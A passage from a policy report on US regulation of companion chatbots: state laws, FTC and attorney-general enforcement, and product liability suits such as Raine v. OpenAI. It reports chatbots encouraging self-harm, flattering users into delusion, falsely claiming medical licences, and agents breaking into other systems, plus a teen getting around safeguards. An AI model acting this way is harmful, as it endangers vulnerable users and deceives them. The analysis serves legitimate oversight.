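Outside audits were proposed again in January 2026, this time only for children's safety. OpenAI and Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure, the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), that included independent audits with reports to the state. Child-safety and civil society groups criticised the measure and the attempt to bypass the legislature, and the sponsors halted the measure. Legislators then built on its framework in two parallel bills, SB 1119 and AB 2023.

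Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, also called Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the act. The act uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, which strengthens the case that the definition includes general assistants.

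The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), keeps the audit but removes much of the access to it that outsiders would have had under the June draft, summarised in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026).

| | Draft of 25 June 2026 | Law signed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of audits | Every year | Every two years, the first by January 2029 for existing products |
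| What the attorney general receives | The full audit report | A summary from the company; the full report only on request, for cause |
| What researchers receive | Anonymised totals from audits, and possibly reports under a confidentiality agreement | Nothing beyond what the public sees |
| What the public receives | An annual report by the attorney general | A high-level summary posted by the company |
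| Evidence for the company's risk assessment | Had to include data from actual use | A summary of any evaluations, with no explicit duty to use such data |

A company officer must confirm that the summary for the attorney general is accurate, but not under penalty of perjury. The legislature said it kept the full reports confidential to protect companies' proprietary information. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had called the draft's requirements overly prescriptive and burdensome, and a startup group had objected to its costs. *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, quotes Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, one of the bill's authors, as saying they had negotiated with stakeholders for months and "held the line on the essential safeguards". The published record doesn't show who asked for each change.

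Auditors can see all the documents they reasonably need, though the company may require them to read the documents on its premises and may forbid copying. Auditors must describe how the company tested its safeguards. The law does not require them to read a sample of conversations, measure false negatives or repeat the company's tests. An auditor could therefore conclude that a company had followed its policies without learning how often its chatbot failed suicidal teenagers.

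The audit requirement also leaves out many products. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, and that would almost certainly include a business the size of Character.AI. A company that bars children, as Anthropic does, has to check ages and explain how it does so, but it does not need an audit. No audit has to examine how a chatbot treats adults in distress.

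SB 1119's rules for auditors depend on whether a separate bill, AB 1405, passes. SB 1119 has two versions of its audit section, and only the version that applies if AB 1405 fails spells out the auditor's independence and requires a signature under penalty of perjury. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) reported that Newsom signed two bills on standards for outside AI audits on the same day he signed SB 1119.

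Some of SB 1119's other duties, which begin in July 2027, may produce more useful evidence than the audits. If a company alerts a parent to an imminent threat, or learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of its chatbot, it must keep the relevant conversations in an exportable form for at least three years. Families and courts could then examine records that would otherwise disappear. But the duty begins only once the company knows of the danger, so it doesn't preserve conversations whose risk the company never noticed.

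When a chatbot detects a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, the law lets the company offer the child a direct connection to a crisis line instead of alerting parents. A tester who saw no parent alert would therefore need to check for that connection before reporting a violation. Lecher's description is stricter than the law's text, saying that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

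### New York and the other states

New York has passed two laws. The first took effect on 5 November 2025 (Knobbe Martens, *State Spotlight*) and protects users of all ages (Morrison Foerster, *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the second, S9051B, on 28 October 2026. It forbids a dozen kinds of "unsafe" chatbot behaviour with children, including flattery, encouraging secrecy and claiming to have emotions (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

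| | California SB 243 | California SB 1119 | New York, 2025 law | New York S9051B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Chatbots that can meet social needs; all users | Same definition; mainly companies that allow children | Chatbots that sustain human-like relationships; all users | Chatbots that give ongoing, adaptive responses; users under 18 |
| Main duty | Maintain and publish a crisis protocol | Assess risks; protect children in a crisis | Maintain a crisis protocol; disclose that the chatbot is AI | Avoid 12 kinds of unsafe features |
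| Report | Annual referral count and protocols | Audit summaries to the state and public | None | None |
| Outside audit | None | Every two years | None | None |
| Enforcer | Injured people | Public prosecutors; harmed children and their parents | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Penalty | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation | Up to $5,000 per child for negligence, $15,000 if intentional; actual damages in private suits | Up to $15,000 a day | Can include damages, shutdown of the chatbot and destruction of data |
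| Start date | January 2026; reports from July 2027 | Main duties July 2027; audits by 2029 | November 2025 | January 2027 |

S9051B requires no report or audit, but it makes a tester's evidence more valuable. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, by the consultant Brinsa (2026), notes that the law covers behaviour "at any point" in an interaction and does not expressly require a repeated pattern. One recorded conversation might therefore be enough to support a case. Under California's SB 1119, a company can defend itself against the same recording by showing that it took "reasonable measures". The New York attorney general could also run such tests. However, one available penalty, an order to destroy data, could hinder outsiders by erasing the record of how the chatbot had behaved.

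Connecticut's SB 5 could give test results a similar role. It forbids offering a companion chatbot to a minor if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is "capable of" certain harmful interactions. A single documented failure shows that a chatbot is capable of such an interaction, and after a group publishes it, the company can hardly call the next one unforeseeable. Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations* reports that companies must also make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts.

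The other states' laws share the basic crisis protocol but differ in coverage and in what they add to it:

| State | Coverage | Notable feature | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | Any bot that simulates human conversation | Ban on offering minors a chatbot capable of specified harms | October 2026 or 2027 (legal summaries differ) |
| Colorado | Any bot that simulates human conversation | Extra steps for repeated or severe signs of crisis | 2027 |
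| Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska | Any bot that simulates human conversation | Extra protections for minors | 2027 |
| Georgia | Relationship-type chatbots | Extra steps for repeated or severe signs of crisis | 2027 |
| Hawaii | Relationship-type chatbots, with no exemption for business bots | "Evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts | In force |
| Oregon | Relationship-type chatbots | Further help, based on clinical practice, if suicidal statements continue | January 2027 |
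| Rhode Island | Relationship-type chatbots | No extra protections for minors | 2027 |
| Washington | Relationship-type chatbots | No chatbot may claim to be human | January 2027 |

Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) gives the January dates for Oregon and Washington. The total number of state laws depends on what counts as a companion chatbot law. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* lists twelve enacted in 2026 alone, while Tobey and colleagues count twelve including laws from 2025.

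Oregon's rule is unusually easy to test from outside. A company must use clinical expertise to decide how its chatbot helps someone who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving a referral. Testers could use the scripted refusals from Nepal and colleagues to check whether the chatbot does anything more than repeat the hotline number.

Rules that Colorado's attorney general proposed in August 2026 may lead to better records for regulators. They set out how to judge whether a company has taken reasonable measures to protect minors. Tobey and colleagues report that the factors include how effective the safeguards are and how well the company tests, monitors, fixes and documents them. A company that expects to be judged on these factors has a reason to keep results that the attorney general could later demand. The public would not automatically see them.

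SB 1119 appears to be the only one of these laws that requires an outside audit. Tobey and colleagues, writing just before Newsom signed it, found no such requirement among the themes common to the 12 states. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois will require annual outside audits of developers of the most advanced models from 2028, but that law is not a companion chatbot law.

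### Enforcement so far

Most of these laws take effect in 2027, so there has been little time to enforce them. No referral count is due yet under SB 243, for example, so nobody can challenge a false one. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) reported in July that attorneys general were relying on long-standing laws instead of new AI statutes. Eight states also used their consumer protection laws when they sued OpenAI in October.

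Early enforcement will probably depend on private plaintiffs in California and on attorneys general elsewhere. California's attorney general must set up a public channel for complaints about companion chatbots by January 2028. SB 1119 also requires companies to let outsiders report incidents directly to them. The June draft would have let people read one another's reports, which could have revealed a repeated fault, but the final law does not.

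### Federal attempts to override the states

Companies could escape some of these duties if federal law preempted, or overrode, the state laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump then issued an executive order against state AI laws, but JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation* says an exception in the order probably protects the core of most chatbot bills. An executive order can't cancel a state law without Congress or a court. Thirty-six attorneys general warned Congress that preemption would have "disastrous consequences".

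JD Supra notes that laws that also protect adults, such as Oregon's, face more uncertainty. The same reasoning applies to SB 243. If Congress overrode state chatbot laws but made an exception for children, California might keep its child-safety audits but lose the referral count, because that count includes adults. By late October 2026, according to Levy, Congress had done little to regulate AI, and Trump was still warning states not to regulate it.

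### The dispute over a patchwork of rules

The industry's first argument for a single national rule is the number of state rules. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in one year and describes the rules as increasingly fragmented. A company usually runs one chatbot for the whole country, but that chatbot may be classified as a companion in one state and an ordinary assistant in the next. Large companies can pay lawyers to sort this out, while a startup may have to leave a state or drop a useful feature.

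Vague rules could also make chatbots worse at helping people. New York restricts the use of a child's health information from an earlier session or more than 12 hours ago. Brinsa relays an example from the Future of Privacy Forum in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks about a chocolate bar the next day, but the chatbot may not use the earlier message to warn them. The same restriction could affect OpenAI's safety summaries of earlier chats, unless one of the law's exceptions applies. California avoided this problem by exempting information needed for a child's safety from its limits on memory.

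New York also restricts unprompted emotional questions that go beyond a direct response to the child. A chatbot that noticed a teenager becoming withdrawn and asked how they felt might break that rule, although a clinician might ask the same question. No company can guarantee that a language model will never produce a forbidden sentence, so the safest legal course may be to end emotional conversations early, which would also fail users in distress. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, says the law could restrict tutoring and homework tools and raises free-speech concerns. TechNet's coalition argued that private lawsuits under SB 243 punish trivial glitches and that a single public enforcer would apply the rules more consistently.

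Supporters of state laws answer that the alternative has been no rule at all. Congress has not set a national standard, and children already use these products. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's bill in the state Assembly, said lawmakers could not tell parents they took children's safety seriously unless they acted. Supporters also consider rules about a company's procedures too weak, because simulated friendship is part of the danger. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) therefore supports banning such features for children outright. A rule about the product itself also spares a grieving family from having to prove that a company's internal process was unreasonable.

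Child-safety advocates can also argue that state laws differ less than the number of bills suggests. Most bills never become law, and the laws that have passed share core requirements for disclosure and crisis referral. A company can follow the strictest version everywhere, as carmakers have often done with California's emissions rules. Companies also help shape the differences they complain about. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products.

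For outsiders trying to check a chatbot, the most serious problem with differing state laws is that companies could report figures nobody can compare. A national rule could fix this by defining a disclosure, a referral and a missed case the same way for every company. But a federal law that overrode the states without requiring any figures would remove the one figure California requires companies to report. States could also make their figures comparable without Congress by adopting a common reporting form, as they already do in insurance regulation.

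## Consumer protection law

The state chatbot laws set out what companies must disclose, while consumer protection law applies to whatever a company has chosen to tell the public. A company can therefore be required to prove a claim it made in a blog post. The FTC enforces a national ban on unfair or deceptive practices, and every state has a similar law.

### When a claim needs proof

Under the FTC's test, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning something likely to affect what that person buys or does. The agency presumes that claims about health and safety are material. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone was harmed. Leaving out an important fact can also be deceptive.

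A company needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. How much evidence it needs depends on the type of claim, the harm if the claim is false, the cost of better evidence and what experts in the field would expect. A company that cites tests must have tests that show what it says they show. The regulator can therefore win by showing that the company had too little evidence when it made the claim, without proving the claim false.

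The FTC applied this rule in a 2025 settlement with Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. The FTC alleged that the tool had been built for academic writing and that independent testing found it 53 per cent accurate on general text. A distress detector could fail in the same way if a company tested it on explicit statements of distress and then advertised it for all teenagers.

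OpenAI's statement that inadequate replies had become 65 to 80 per cent less common is also an objective claim that cites measurements. In an investigation, the FTC could demand the rubric, conversations and sampling method that OpenAI left out of its post. OpenAI might argue that a safety report is research, not marketing. A statement such as "we care about safety" is much harder to challenge, because no test could disprove it.

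A practice can be unfair even if the company made no claim about it. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

### A parent alert that never comes

Suppose a company tells parents it will alert them when their teenager shows signs of acute distress, and testers then find that some alerts never come.

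| Test | What the regulator would have to show | Records it would demand |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Parents would reasonably expect an alert in a crisis, and alerts often fail to arrive | Every version of the promise, research on how parents understood it, and the alert logs |
| Reasonable basis | The company lacked adequate evidence when it made the promise | Tests completed by that date, with their methods and error rates, and the approval to publish |
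| Unfairness | The faulty alerts are likely to cause serious harm that parents can't avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh | Reports of harm, parents' complaints, known faults, and fixes the company considered and rejected |

Whether a claim is deceptive depends partly on its wording. "Parents will be alerted" is a stronger promise than "parents may be alerted in some cases", and a qualification on a help page does little for parents who never see it. Suppose investigators link 100 accounts to parents' accounts a week before a test, send an explicit disclosure from each, and receive no alert for 23. The true failure rate for such disclosures is then probably between 15 and 32 per cent. Linking the accounts early would answer OpenAI's objection to the test of ChatGPT for Teens, that the accounts were too new.

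The alert logs would show whether the classifier, the reviewer or the delivery had failed. They wouldn't include real crises that the classifier never flagged, so the regulator would also need to send its own test messages or review a sample of unflagged conversations.

The reasonable-basis test concerns what the company knew on the day it made the promise. Perhaps it had tested only the classifier, which caught 90 per cent of crises. If reviewers approve 90 per cent of the correct flags, and 95 per cent of approved alerts reach the parent, the chance that a crisis leads to an alert is:

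0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 77%

Nearly one crisis in four would produce no alert, even though every stage works at least 90 per cent of the time. A test of the classifier alone supports a claim that the system detects crises, but not a promise that parents will be alerted.

Unfairness is the hardest of the three to prove here. A teenager could die after a missed alert, and parents who receive no alert can't tell whether there was nothing to report or the alert failed. But the company could say that the teenager's crisis began elsewhere, that parents have other ways to notice it, and that a more sensitive system would send more false alarms and discourage teenagers from confiding in anyone. Evidence that managers had rejected a cheap fix engineers proposed for lost alerts would rebut much of this defense.

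The FTC has sent demands like these before. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the FTC's demand to OpenAI in an earlier investigation covered all public statements about OpenAI's products' capabilities and accuracy, disclosures of their risks, and research on how consumers understood them. A similar demand about alerts would also need to cover the test results and logs.

### The letter from 42 attorneys general

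In December 2025, 42 attorneys general from states and territories wrote to 13 companies about chatbots that flatter users or reinforce their delusions. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Character Technologies and the companion app Replika (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, 2025). The letter cited several deaths, including the suicides of a 14-year-old and a 16-year-old.

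The attorneys general's most important demand for outsiders concerned audits. Storyboard18 reports that they wanted academic or civil society groups to test models before release, without retaliation, and "to publish their findings without prior approval from the company". According to PYMNTS, state and federal regulators could also review the audits. California's later audit law is much weaker on this point because it lets the company write the public summary.

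The attorneys general also wanted companies to treat mental health incidents more like security breaches. Companies would publish timelines for detecting and responding to harmful replies, and directly notify users who had been exposed to them. Fox Rothschild (2025), a law firm, lists further demands for recall procedures, permanent on-screen warnings and named executives responsible for the work. If companies had to notify users, outsiders could count the notices, but these would cover only the harmful replies a company had found.

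The letter asked for commitments by 16 January 2026 but could not compel them, and it closed with "We respectfully urge you", as quoted by Inside Investigator. In January, OpenAI and Common Sense Media proposed their ballot measure on audits. In June, after a coalition of states began investigating OpenAI, the company said it was cooperating and would "engage constructively", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). Neither step gave auditors the freedom to publish, which the letter had asked for.

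### The states' lawsuits

Eleven states have since brought cases that concern users in distress or chatbots posing as clinicians. Eight of them had signed the letter.

| Case | Main legal basis | Relevant allegation | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky v. Character Technologies | Consumer protection and privacy law | Chatbots encouraged self-harm and starvation | More of the complaint became public in October 2026 |
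| Pennsylvania v. Character Technologies | Medical licensing law | Chatbots practised medicine without a licence | Filed in May 2026 |
| Florida v. OpenAI and Sam Altman | Consumer protection law, with negligence, product liability and other claims | OpenAI called ChatGPT safe while it promoted self-harm | Request for a temporary injunction, September 2026 |
| Eight states v. OpenAI | Consumer protection law | ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves, and OpenAI misled the public about safety | Filed separately in October 2026 |

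Kentucky brought the first state action against an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). The newly public parts of the complaint describe conversations from 2025, some allegedly with children. In *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, the reporter Oberoi (2026) could not reproduce the behaviour, but Character.AI had added safeguards since those conversations. The stored conversations matter because a failed attempt in 2026 can't show what the product did in 2025.

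Pennsylvania's case shows how little evidence some laws require. The state wants an injunction under its Medical Practice Act, and the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) notes that the state doesn't have to show that anyone was injured. A recorded conversation in which a chatbot claims to be a licensed doctor may therefore be central evidence. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reports that characters on five other sites, including Replika and Nomi.AI, also gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when a reporter asked. However, the licensing law covers what a chatbot claims to be and do, and barely addresses how well an ordinary assistant responds to someone in crisis.

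Character Technologies' bankruptcy affects both cases. American bankruptcy law generally lets a state continue a suit brought to protect the public, but the state has to seek any money it wins through the bankruptcy court.

Florida's suit is the most detailed of those against OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI told the public that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" and underwent adequate safety testing, and that the company cut months of testing for GPT-4o to a week to launch before Google. If internal records confirm that testing was cut short, the claim about testing would be easier to disprove than a general statement that safety is part of the company's mission.

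Florida objects that parent alerts work only for linked accounts, and only in "limited situations". It doesn't allege that promised alerts failed to arrive. Most of its evidence comes from public sources, including news reports, other lawsuits and the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test with 13-year-old personas. Outside testing has helped Florida bring its case, but the state will need OpenAI's own records to show what the company knew.

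The case has moved slowly. A federal judge returned it to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida then asked for an order that would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from misrepresenting its safety (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). None of the main remedies sought in the original suit, as listed by the privacy group EPIC, would make OpenAI publish a failure rate.

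Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their suits against OpenAI on 14 October. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), from the newsletter Platformer, compares them to New Mexico's case against Meta. A jury there imposed $375 million in penalties because Meta had told the public its platforms were safe for children when, the state argued, it knew they weren't. A judge later added $567 million in other relief.

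Platformer expects OpenAI to argue that ChatGPT's replies are protected speech and that the people harmed were already in crisis. Both arguments are weaker against a claim of deceptive marketing, because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising and a state can prove deception without proving that a chatbot caused a death. OpenAI can also point to its newer safeguards; it says it has built age-specific protections and will keep improving them. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the allegations may predate ChatGPT for Teens, though the states say it is far from clear that the current version is safer. Separately, 42 states led by New York are still investigating the company, according to Platformer.

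### Complaints and subpoenas at the FTC

Advocacy groups can ask the FTC to investigate, but they can't make it act. In January 2025, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project filed a complaint about Replika. They alleged that its maker used deceptive marketing, including unsupported claims about mental health benefits, and encouraged emotional dependence. That June, the Consumer Federation of America and other groups complained about characters on Character.AI and Meta's platforms that posed as therapists. Complaints can draw attention to a product, but filing one doesn't give a group access to the company's records.

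The FTC's current investigation of AI companies, first reported in September 2026, has that access. On 14 October the agency sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that each was more than 50 pages long and requested documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. The FTC also planned to send demands to other AI organisations. A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas but declined further comment, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

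The reports focus on AI agents that broke into other systems and don't mention users in distress. The requests about safeguards and marketing could still cover crisis referrals or parent alerts, depending on their terms.

### What a settlement can require

Most consumer protection cases end in a settlement, often in the form of a court or agency order. Such an order can forbid a claim unless the company has evidence for it, and can require the company to test regularly and keep the results for years. Workado had to stop making unsupported accuracy claims, keep its evidence and email affected customers. An order on parent alerts could require a company to test the whole process after each major update and keep the results, including the failures.

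The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can seek large penalties if the company later breaks an order. States can often seek penalties for a first violation. Florida's law allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation counts as wilful if the company should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

An order binds only the company that accepts it. In August 2026 Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures in a settlement worth up to $18 billion, then urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. If only OpenAI had to publish its alert failures, parents might think its alerts were worse than those of a company that published nothing.

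### How outside assessments became hollow

For more than a decade, FTC privacy orders have required companies to have outsiders assess their privacy programmes, usually every two years for 20 years. Facebook's experience shows how little such an assessment can reveal. The accounting firm PwC, which assessed Facebook under a 2012 order, concluded that the company's controls worked effectively enough to protect users' privacy from February 2015 to February 2017.

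During that period, Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data about its users through an outside app. The episode affected up to 87 million people and became a public scandal in 2018. The following year Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the 2012 order. The assessment had not prevented the problem or brought it to public attention.

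Part of the problem was that the company chose and paid the assessor and largely defined the controls to be assessed. In 2018 the lawyer Megan Gray reviewed such assessments and found that they often relied on management's statements. An assessor could confirm that a company had a procedure for vetting apps and followed it, without finding out whether apps were still misusing data. The public usually saw a redacted report, if any.

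Twitter had been under a similar order since 2011. According to the FTC, from 2013 to 2019 the company targeted advertising using phone numbers and email addresses that people had given for account security. The order made it possible to penalize Twitter, which paid $150 million in 2022, but years of required assessments had not stopped the practice.

A chatbot assessment could go wrong in the same way. An assessor might confirm that a company has a written crisis protocol, trains its reviewers and sends an alert whenever they approve one. The company would pass even if its classifier missed half of all teenagers in crisis, because the missed conversations would never reach a reviewer. Facebook's 2019 order partly addressed this weakness by requiring assessors to do their own fact-finding, sampling and testing instead of relying mainly on management, and by letting the FTC approve or remove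 them. A chatbot order would need at least the same terms, and would also have to require the assessor to look for missed cases as well as review the company's documents.

### Whether liability teaches companies to say less

The main objection to this approach is that it penalizes companies for being open. Regulators can challenge a published figure far more easily than a statement that a company "takes safety seriously". Google, which has published no test scores for Gemini's handling of distress, has fewer numbers to defend than OpenAI.

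Florida's complaint uses OpenAI's own statements to argue that the company knew of ChatGPT's dangers. It quotes the 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which warned that the model might give harmful advice in response to unsafe requests, and OpenAI's later admission that an update had made GPT-4o "overly supportive but disingenuous". Lawyers at other companies may well conclude that publishing frank safety reports will help future plaintiffs.

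A company can violate consumer protection law without making a false statement. Leaving out a serious risk can be deceptive, and a practice can be unfair even if the company promised nothing. Florida makes both kinds of argument, alleging that OpenAI failed to warn users and released a dangerous product without adequate testing. But these cases are harder to win than one about a specific false statement, so companies still gain some protection by saying less.

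Companies also have commercial reasons to make promises. Parents are more likely to allow a chatbot if the company promises to alert them in an emergency, and a vague promise is less reassuring. The law doesn't require companies to promise perfect alerts. "Our tests detected 80 per cent of explicit disclosures, and alerts can take several hours" is safer to publish than "parents will be alerted", provided the tests support it. It is also more useful to parents, who then know not to rely on the alert alone.

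That reply works less well for voluntary safety statistics than for promises, because few customers read the statistics and plaintiffs can quote them. Requiring disclosure would remove the advantage of silence, but California's SB 243 requires too little disclosure to achieve this. Legislators could also limit the use of honestly reported failure rates as evidence that a company acted wilfully. Similarly, pilots in the United States can often avoid a penalty by promptly reporting their own unintentional violations. The protection for chatbot companies would have to exclude those that hid known failures or kept making a promise after their own tests had disproved it.

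## Product liability lawsuits

Private injury suits are about what happened to particular users, while the states' cases are mostly about what chatbot companies told the public. To win compensation, a family has to show what the chatbot wrote, what the company knew and how the two led to the injury. A court can order the company to hand over relevant records, so a lawsuit can uncover facts that no tester can reach. But the case can take years and end before the public sees any of those facts.

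### What a plaintiff has to prove

Most of the suits against OpenAI are in California, where plaintiffs usually combine several claims:

| Claim | What the plaintiff has to show, besides an injury |
|---|---|
| Design defect, by consumer expectations | The product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect in foreseeable use |
| Design defect, by risk and benefit | The design contributed to the injury; the company then has to prove that its benefits outweigh its risks |
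| Failure to warn | The company knew or could have known of a risk that ordinary users would not recognise, and gave no adequate warning |
| Negligence | The company did not take reasonable care in designing, testing or supervising the product |

The two tests for design defect require very different evidence. The parents of Adam Raine, the 16-year-old in the best-known case, argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). One transcript might be enough to prove that. But California courts reserve this test for products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience, and OpenAI could argue that few jurors know how a language model should perform in a months-long conversation.

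Under the risk-benefit test, a court considers how likely and how serious the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what it would have cost. These questions concern all users, so the answers depend on failure rates and false-alarm rates that companies have not published. Outsiders could therefore learn much more from a trial under this test than from one about consumer expectations. In many other states, the plaintiff has to prove that a practical, safer design existed.

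Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports the Raines' allegation that OpenAI already blocks users who seek copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm. However, in the earlier example of 100,000 conversations, a rule that ended every flagged conversation would cut off 999 people who were not at real risk, along with the 95 who were. It might also harm some of the 95, since users in distress have described refusals as shaming.

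### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia brought the first major case in October 2024, in a federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after forming what she alleges was an intense emotional relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. She sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, and she ruled on their request in May 2025. A judge deciding such a request assumes that the allegations are true and considers only whether the law would allow the claims, so the ruling did not determine what caused the death.

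The defendants argued that Character.AI is a service and that strict product liability does not apply to services. Conway held that it is a product to the extent that a claim concerns faults in the app itself and not the "ideas or expressions" in it (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). A missing age check is clearly a fault in the app. A reply that encourages self-harm is harder to classify, because it is both an expression and a result of how the company trained the model. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) observes that plaintiffs now focus their complaints on guardrails, default settings and escalation. This makes records of how the safeguards worked more likely to come up in discovery.

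On free speech, Conway wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate" why words strung together by a language model are speech, according to Futurism. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output is protected, but did not rule it out. She also let Character Technologies assert its users' right to receive speech. The companies can cite a 1991 case in which a federal appeals court refused to treat a mushroom guide's contents as a product, although readers who relied on it had been poisoned. Plaintiffs can answer that nobody at Character Technologies chose the words Setzer read, whereas a person wrote the mushroom guide and meant what it said.

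A third possible defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online platforms from liability as the publisher of information that someone else provides. It protects social networks from many suits over their users' posts, but it fits chatbots less well because the company's own model composes the replies. A company could still argue that the content comes from the user's prompts and other people's writing. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 in its motion, so Conway did not decide whether it applied.

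Conway dismissed a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress but let most of the case continue, including claims against Google and the founders, according to Tech Justice Law, an organisation that represented Garcia. In July 2025 she refused to let the defendants appeal immediately, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No jury weighed the evidence and no appeals court reviewed the ruling, which other judges are free to reject.

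Even if another court calls a chatbot a service, its maker could still lose on a negligence claim. In *Social Media Cases* (2023), a Los Angeles Superior Court judge held that social media platforms are not products for product liability purposes but let negligence claims proceed. Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) reports that this litigation produced a verdict against social media companies in March 2026, one of two that month.

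### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son Adam's suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from telling his parents. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence, but never stopped the conversations. If this is right, the classifier detected the danger, and the failure was in how OpenAI had designed the product to respond. In October 2025 the Raines amended their complaint to allege intentional misconduct, claiming that OpenAI had loosened its models' instructions on suicide in the year before Adam's death.

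OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer that November. It argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT, broken terms of use that bar minors from using it without a parent's consent, and got around its safeguards. It said he had shown serious risk factors for years before using the chatbot, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also invoked Section 230. The company said the complaint quoted his chats selectively, and gave the court fuller transcripts under seal. The family's lawyer replied that OpenAI was blaming a teenager for using ChatGPT the way it was designed to work.

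The 377 flags and the 100 referrals can both be accurate. A count of referrals means little without the number of disclosures, and the same is true of the annual count that California will require. The referrals could have come in response to most of Adam's explicit statements, or clustered in a few early conversations and stopped when he needed them most. The full log would show which happened, but the public can't read it.

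The case is still pending. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re* (2026), issued by Judge Stephen Murphy in February, coordinated it with 11 others. OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. The order paused disputes over discovery and the legal soundness of the claims until a new judge took charge. By August that judge, Ethan Schulman, had appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Microsoft is now also a defendant in the coordinated litigation.

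### The later suits

Seven of the other coordinated cases were filed in November 2025. They concern six adults and a 17-year-old, four of whom died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025). According to their petition for coordination, these seven cases and Raine all involve GPT-4o and harm in or after April 2025. The same internal tests could therefore serve as evidence in all eight.

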